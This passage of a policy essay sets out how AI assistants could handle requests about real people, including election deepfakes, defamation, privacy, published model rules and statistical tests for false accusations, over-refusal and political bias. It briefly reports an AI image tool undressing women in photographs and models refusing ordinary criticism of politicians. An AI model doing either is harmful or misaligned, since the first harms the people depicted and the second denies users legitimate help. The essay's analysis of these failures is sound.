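The assistant should apply the rule to flattering fakes too. A fake video of firefighters cheering the senator deceives voters as much as a fake video of them booing her. California's law ignored flattering fakes, and a company that did the same would in effect help candidates who want to look better than they are. O'Brien's picture of Trump endorsing a Democrat would be fine as a cartoon. Otherwise, people who follow politics will see that it's a joke, but others could take it as news.

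The date of an election should have very little effect on which deepfakes an AI assistant will make. Minnesota's law covers the 90 days before an election, so a fake confession would be legal under it 91 days before. The law may not apply after election day, when a recount might be under way. Early voting and permanent online copies make such dates even less useful. A company can reasonably check political requests more carefully close to a vote, but it should forbid the same fakes all year.

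An assistant should be strictest about false information on voting itself, whether in text, sound or pictures. It should not write a message from a county clerk that gives the wrong polling day, or a realistic announcement that a candidate has withdrawn. Mendez suggested that a narrower law might cover this category, because the facts are easy to check and a mistake can make someone lose their vote. If a user needs an example for training poll workers, the assistant can write one with an invented county and candidate.

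The judges put great faith in answering falsehoods with facts, and an assistant can help. If a voter asks about the Obermark library video, the assistant should look for his actual statements and say what it finds. It should not call a video fake merely because he denies it, since a politician can dismiss a real recording as a deepfake. Obermark has no press office, so the assistant may help him most by drafting a two-sentence correction for the local paper and a report to the platform.

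### A clip of the senator conceding

Three hours before the polls close on election day, a user asks for a 20-second clip of Senator Haldane conceding.

In the deceptive version, the clip must look like phone footage from her campaign headquarters, with her own face and voice. The assistant should refuse, even if the user says it is a prank. Supporters on their way to vote might turn around, and no correction would reach them all before eight. A real concession has no legal effect on the count, but many voters don't know that. The assistant should also decline to write the speech as a realistic press release, because the user could send that to reporters. If the user only wants to know whether she has conceded, the assistant can search for the answer and explain that votes still count until the polls close.

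The assistant should still refuse if the user offers to put "AI-generated" in the corner. Montana's law might allow the clip if the label used the required wording, and in Minnesota a clear label could mean that the clip wasn't a deepfake. But the senator hasn't agreed to the clip, someone could crop out the label in seconds, and Musk shared the Harris parody without its label.

The answer could be different if the senator's own campaign wanted the clip to teach volunteers about deepfakes, and she had verified her consent. The label should then run across her face for the whole clip, and the soundtrack should repeat it every few seconds. The assistant should still suggest a less dangerous script, such as the senator naming her favourite soup. That version would teach the volunteers just as much and do little harm if it leaked.

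The comic version is easy to allow. It is an animated cartoon in which the senator concedes to a golden retriever that has won all nine counties, and the dog eats her speech. The assistant can make it on election day without a label, because even a two-second excerpt is recognizably a cartoon. The assistant should give the senator a voice that nobody could mistake for her own, since someone might share the audio alone. If the user says the joke needs her real voice, the assistant can offer to lengthen the dog's victory speech instead.

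## Writing the rules and testing whether a model follows them

AI companies publish separate rules for their models and for the people who use them. OpenAI's rules for its models are in the Model Spec, and Anthropic's are in Claude's constitution. Both companies also have usage policies, which bind users. A company can therefore let its model write something but forbid users to distribute it, as OpenAI does with some campaign material.

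### What the published rules cover

In the October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) forbids its models to give out private or sensitive information about people, even if it is somewhere online. For public figures, the model can provide information that is generally public and unlikely to cause harm. For example, a Toronto resident can get the mayor's office number but not her personal mobile number. Neither users nor developers can override this rule. The rule doesn't apply to material the user supplies, so the model can turn a user's alumni directory into a spreadsheet of names and phone numbers.

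Anthropic's *Usage Policy* focuses more on the user's purpose. It bans compiling dossiers on people to harass, intimidate or harm them, but generally allows journalism. This approach suits a reporter investigating Senator Haldane's donors, but it is weaker against a stalker, who won't mention his purpose.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, prohibit defamation without defining it. Anthropic bans deceptive or misleading information about a person, whether or not it harms their reputation. These rules address users who want to spread a falsehood, but do little about an assistant that invents an accusation when the user wanted the truth.

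The Model Spec lists damaging errors about people as a risk, but it relies on general duties to avoid mistakes and express uncertainty. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an update in August 2026 clarified how models should handle "false or unsupported premises". That should help with questions such as "Why did Dr Haldane lose her licence?"

A bigger weakness is that developers can override the October 2025 Spec's truthfulness default with an explicit instruction. Anthropic doesn't let companies that build on Claude instruct it to give users false information that could deceive them. No developer should be able to override the rule against invented accusations.

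OpenAI's models may criticise politicians freely, write a persuasive speech for a candidate, and argue any side of a question. They shouldn't avoid a topic merely because it is controversial. But they may not write a letter that plays on a particular neighbour's insecurities to turn him against the mayor. This restriction depends on who the letter is meant to persuade, so it doesn't protect the mayor from harsh criticism.

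OpenAI's rules for users are stricter. Under its *Political Campaigning Restrictions*, a candidate can get help with a speech that a person will deliver, but nobody may use OpenAI's services to produce "scaled campaign messaging". Glenn Obermark could therefore have an assistant draft his speech for the school gym, but probably not a leaflet for 3,000 households. OpenAI says these limits give society time to adapt to AI. They hurt candidates like Obermark, who can't afford a consultant, the most.

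Anthropic moved in the other direction when its *Usage policy update* (2025) replaced a broad ban on campaign and lobbying content with narrower rules against deception and voter targeting. The narrower rules are better because a broad ban also blocks harmless material, such as an honest leaflet.

Several rules against abuse are too broad when applied to politicians. Anthropic forbids users to shame or humiliate individuals, and Google's generative AI policy of December 2024 prohibits insults along with harassment and bullying. Neither rule exempts officials, so a reviewer who read them literally could apply them to a roast of Senator Haldane. OpenAI tells its models to avoid gratuitous abuse unless the user explicitly asks for it. But its example is a professor who wants a roast of himself, so it is unclear whether the exception covers roasts of other people.

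Anthropic exempts "clearly disclosed parody, satire, or fiction" from its ban on impersonation. Google's 2024 policy prohibits undisclosed impersonation meant to deceive and allows for artistic exceptions. OpenAI's usage policies don't mention satire, but its Model Spec lets the model invent government statistics for a satirical article because the user doesn't expect them to be true. However, people the user sends the article to may believe them. A made-up quotation from Obermark is more likely to hurt a particular person than a made-up unemployment rate is.

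OpenAI still bans using a person's likeness without consent in ways that "could confuse authenticity", which doesn't cover cartoons. This is better than the rule in OpenAI's *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* (2025), which required explicit consent to edit any picture of a real person. Anthropic's election rules prohibit synthetic media that falsely appears to come from a candidate, unless the user discloses that it is synthetic. That relies too much on labels, which anyone who reshares the file can crop out.

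Meta and xAI have relied more on legal standards. The policy for Meta's Llama models bans defamatory content and impersonation without consent or legal right. xAI's 2025 policy barred users from violating anyone's privacy or publicity rights, or depicting people pornographically. A model can't use "don't violate publicity rights" to decide whether to draw a governor as a bobblehead. xAI's rule against pornographic depictions was already in effect when Grok began undressing women in photographs.

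None of these policies defines a public figure, and they say little about filters outside the model. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the Spec describes the model, not the whole product, which also includes monitoring and other layers. A company could therefore follow its published rules for the model while a separate filter secretly blocked a mayor's name.

The Spec has a good rule that companies could extend to such filters. If local law requires the model to leave something out, the answer must tell the user what kind of information is missing and why.

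### Firm rules and judgement

Anthropic generally prefers to develop a model's judgement instead of giving it strict rules, because rules can't cover every situation. It accepts that firm rules work better when mistakes would be very harmful, when the model's judgement may be unreliable, or when flexibility would encourage people to manipulate the model.

All of those conditions occur with real people. A sexual image of a private person does severe harm. A model is bad at telling whether it remembers an accusation or has made it up. If a company decides each complaint on its merits without a fixed requirement for evidence, Senator Haldane's lawyers will keep pushing until someone gives in.

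Four rules should therefore be firm. The assistant should not invent accusations, make sexual images of real people, produce realistic video or cloned speech of a living person without that person's consent, or give false information about how to vote. Judgement works better than a fixed rule for tone and for how much of a person's past to include in an answer.

Examples help with both kinds of rule. OpenAI illustrates many of its rules with a compliant answer and a violating one, and the violating answer is often a refusal. A company should do the same for questions about people. It could pair an example of an assistant accusing Dr Haldane of malpractice with one of an assistant refusing to say how the senator voted.

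### A decision procedure

An assistant can take the questions about a request in this order:

1. **What is the user asking for?** It may be a fact, an argument, a joke or story, or a picture or recording. If the request breaks a firm rule, the assistant declines that part. A leaflet usually mixes opinions with facts, so each damaging fact goes through the steps below separately.
2. **Which person does the user mean?** If the context doesn't settle it, the assistant asks. An automated agent with no user present stops.
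3. **Is that person public for this matter?** The answer depends on the person's role and on the subject. If the matter is private, the assistant gives only what the user has a good reason to know, such as whether a dentist has a licence.
4. **Would a reader take the output as fact?** The assistant imagines someone who sees only the headline and the first two sentences. If that person would believe something damaging in a joke or story, the assistant offers a changed version. If the piece is harmless but looks like a real document, it adds a label. An obvious joke or plain opinion skips the next step.
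5. **What supports it?** A roll call or court record is enough for a direct answer. For a credible but unproven allegation, the assistant says who made it. If it finds no reliable support, it leaves the claim out and tells the user. What the user saw counts as support for describing what they saw, but not for a conclusion about it.
6. **Does it use a likeness?** Without verified consent, the assistant replaces a realistic video with a drawing and a cloned voice with a standard one.
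7. **Where will people see it?** The assistant assumes that anything it writes can leave the chat. It takes more care if the user mentions a review page, a mailing or a plan to post the piece under someone's photographs every day.

Each step can lead to one of five actions: answer, answer with attribution, label, offer a changed version, or decline. If the steps point to different actions, the assistant takes the strictest, but only for the part of the request that needs it, so it doesn't refuse a whole leaflet because of one unsupported sentence.

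For the last step, the assistant should rely on what the user has already said rather than ask about their plans. OpenAI tells its models never to ask about intent in order to decide whether to refuse, which is sensible because dishonest users will lie and others may resent the question. The assistant can still ask which Ruth Haldane the user means, because the correct information depends on the answer.

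### Six requests

| Request | What decides it | Action |
|---|---|---|
| A letter to the newspaper calling Senator Haldane a coward and a fraud for voting against a veterans' clinic she had promised to fund | Her promise and her vote are on record, and readers will take "fraud" as an insult about the broken promise | Answer |
| A satirical "leaked memo" telling the senator's staff to applaud whenever she enters a lift | It is silly and harmless, but it looks like a real document | Label, in the memo's heading |
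| "Did Glenn Obermark cheat his workers?" | A local newspaper story quotes a former employee who says he withheld overtime pay, which he denies | Answer with attribution |
| A recorded message to voters in Obermark's voice, for a volunteer who says he agreed | The assistant can't verify his consent | Offer a script for the volunteer to read |
| A one-star review calling Dr Haldane an alcoholic | The patient smelled alcohol on her breath once, which doesn't support the conclusion | Offer a review of what the patient noticed |
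| What time Dr Haldane leaves work and which car she drives | The information is private and has nothing to do with her dentistry | Decline, and offer the practice's phone number |

In the overtime answer, the assistant should give the newspaper story's date and include Obermark's denial. It shouldn't shorten the allegation to "wage theft", which sounds like a proven crime. If the only source were an anonymous comment on a neighbourhood forum, the assistant should say it found no reliable report and leave the comment out.

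The review of the dentist is the hardest case. Even the changed version could drive patients away from her, and the assistant can't check it. But the patient was there, and patients need to be able to describe how a dentist treated them. The assistant can mention that dentists use alcohol-based hand rub all day, and suggest a report to the dental board, which can investigate. If the user then admits to being a rival dentist who has never met her, the assistant should decline to help with the review.

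### Where the rules should differ from the law

The procedure deliberately treats unsupported accusations against private people more strictly than American law does. The assistant leaves them out even when a careful company would not be liable for including them. Users lose very little, because they can still get the dental board's findings, describe their own experience or write a complaint.

The rules should not restrict harsh criticism of officials that the law allows. If a user wants to call a senator a coward, a hypocrite or the worst thing to happen to the state, the assistant should help sharpen the insult and not add an unrequested defence of her. A company could write the rule this way: "Criticism and ridicule of an official's public conduct are allowed, however harsh, if the factual claims have support." This would also keep broad rules against humiliation from shielding officials,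 who need that protection least.

### Testing for false accusations and over-refusal

A model that refuses every question about people will never make a false accusation, so a company also has to test for over-refusal. It can write prompts in pairs, with one that tempts the assistant to accuse someone without support and a similar one that it should fulfil. For example, "Why did Dr Haldane lose her licence?" could go with "How do I check whether a dentist has lost her licence?" The company should report the rates of unsupported accusations and unnecessary refusals separately, since a combined score could hide a model that avoids accusations by refusing to answer.

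Invented people are safe to use in these tests, but the right answer about them is nearly always that the assistant found nothing, so they mainly test whether it abstains. Politicians have public records that staff can use to check answers. To test answers about private people, the company could recruit volunteers, including some who share a name with a criminal.

The more answers a test includes, the lower the rate of false accusations that a clean result can rule out. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no false accusations in *n* independent answers is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a rate of 1% and 300 answers, that chance is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Ruling out a rate above about 1% with 95% confidence therefore takes 300 clean answers, the number used in the retests after a complaint.

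If a model breaks no rules in a test, three divided by the number of answers gives an approximate upper limit on its failure rate, with 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 clean answers, and ruling out 0.01% takes about 30,000. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* describes testing Claude's compliance with the company's election rules using 600 prompts based on how people talk to Claude. Even with a perfect score on 600 independent prompts, the failure rate could still be up to 0.5%.

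OpenAI's Model Spec Evals cover as many of the Spec's rules as possible with a small number of examples. This helps find rules that a model has badly misunderstood, but each rule has too few examples to measure rare failures. If a model followed a rule in five answers out of five, its true failure rate could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence.

These calculations assume that the trials are independent, which they often aren't. Suppose a company asks ten questions about each of 30 people. If the model's errors depend mostly on the person, the test is closer to 30 independent trials than to 300, and even if it finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 10%. Asking one question about each of 300 people would be more informative.

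Companies usually have another model grade the answers, but it makes mistakes too. If it misses a fifth of false accusations, finding none in 300 answers rules out only false-accusation rates above about 1.25%. Staff can estimate how many it misses by adding known false accusations to the answers it grades. They should also read a sample of the refusals, because a polite paragraph that omits how a senator voted is easy to mistake for an answer.

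Finding unequal treatment takes more prompts. Suppose an assistant declines 8% of requests to criticise one party's politicians and 4% of the same requests about the other's. A common standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real gap and a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is none. The number of prompts needed for each party is then:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.08 × 0.92 + 0.04 × 0.96) / (0.08 − 0.04)² ≈ 550

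The 1.96 reflects the risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 reflects the chance of detecting the gap. On average, a test of this size would produce 44 refusals for one party and 22 for the other. With 50 prompts per party, the company would expect four and two, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Detecting a gap between 5% and 4% would take about 6,700 prompts per party. Using the same prompts for both parties and changing only the names usually reduces the number needed.

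The company should test the finished product as well as the model, since a filter may block answers that the model would have given. It should also keep taking complaints after a good result, because finding no false accusations in 3,000 test answers is still compatible with a rate of up to 1,000 per million.

### Studies of even-handedness

*Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (OpenAI, October 2025) tested models with about 500 prompts on 100 topics, worded in ways that ranged from charged liberal to charged conservative. A model scored the answers on five problems, including one-sided coverage, personal opinions and unjustified refusals. Answers were close to neutral on calm prompts but moderately biased on emotional ones, and charged liberal prompts had the largest effect. GPT-5 scored about 30% better than earlier models.

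OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses showed signs of political bias. Most of the responses counted had nothing to do with politics, so the figure doesn't show how often answers about candidates are biased, which is what a voter needs to know.

In November 2025, Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* tested models on 1,350 pairs of prompts. The two prompts in each pair asked for the same kind of help but took opposing political positions. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Opus 4.1 refused 5% of the time, and Grok 4 almost never refused.

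Anthropic released the test so that others could run it. A Claude model did the main grading. Claude was also tested with its usual product instructions, while GPT-5 and Gemini had none. The differences among the top three are too small to mean much. All of these models are now old, so the methods are more useful than the rankings.

In *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (2025), Westwood, Grimmer and Hall asked about 10,000 Americans to judge answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. Respondents, including many Democrats, saw most models as leaning left. Telling a model to be neutral reduced the slant they saw. Using human judges avoids having one model grade another, but people can also see bias in an accurate answer they dislike.

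Those three studies mostly concern policies, and a model could be fair about tax policy but not about the politicians who set it. David Rozado's 2025 report for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, included a test of how models write about public figures, which found warmer language about those on the left. But tone alone can't prove bias, because politicians behave differently. An accurate account of a senator who went to prison will sound colder than one of a senator who did not. The 2026 study in which major models tended to refuse to criticise restrictive leaders tests something closer to what voters need, since a refusal gives them nothing to check.

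A better test would give two invented senators identical records and change only their party, so that their records can't cause any difference in the answers. The company should then repeat the test with real politicians, because models have learned associations with real names. It should compare refusals and factual errors, but it shouldn't expect equally flattering answers. For example, if one senator missed 200 votes and the other missed two, jokes about their attendance should differ.

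### Who should decide who is public

Many people will object that a private company shouldn't decide who counts as a public figure. Senator Haldane may soon vote on a bill to regulate the company, which gives it a reason to please her or to help her critics. Dr Haldane may not know that the company has classified her. The Oversight Board's *Claude’s Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight* warns that social media companies' stated ideals gave way to their commercial incentives, and calls for outside oversight of Anthropic's rules.

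The company still has to decide who counts as public and who counts as private. If it treats everyone the same way, its assistant will either refuse to discuss a senator's donors or agree to discuss a dentist's divorce. Letting people opt out, as OpenAI does for images, favours those who know how to ask. Leaving the decision to the model would only hide it. OpenAI argues that if the only rule were to be helpful and safe, nobody could debate where the limits should be.

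Courts can't take over either, because they decide who is a public figure one lawsuit at a time, usually years after the statement. A government list would be worse, since politicians would have a say in who may criticise them.

A company can make its power to decide who counts as public less dangerous by relying on facts that others decide, such as who holds office or is on the ballot. The procedure also limits the harm from mistakes because it requires support for a damaging claim whether the person is public or private. If the assistant wrongly treats Obermark as public, it may discuss his store's finances too freely, but it still isn't allowed to make up an accusation of theft.

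The objection is right about secrecy. The legal scholar Yuval Shany and his co-authors criticise parts of Claude's constitution, but according to the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, they welcome its release because it lets outsiders evaluate Anthropic's approach. Publication is worth much less if companies can keep other rules secret. *On OpenAI’s Model Spec 2.0* includes the complaint that a full published specification has little use unless the company commits to keep publishing all of it.

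OpenAI has also asked outsiders about the rules themselves. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) describes pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules. OpenAI acknowledged that the participants did not yet represent the wider public. Such consultation can improve a general rule, but it won't help Dr Haldane if the company applies that rule to her wrongly. She needs to be able to appeal to someone who didn't make the original decision, and to get written reasons. Outside researchers should be able to examine a sample of those appeals, with private people's names removed, to see whether public figures such as senators win more often than private people such as dentists.
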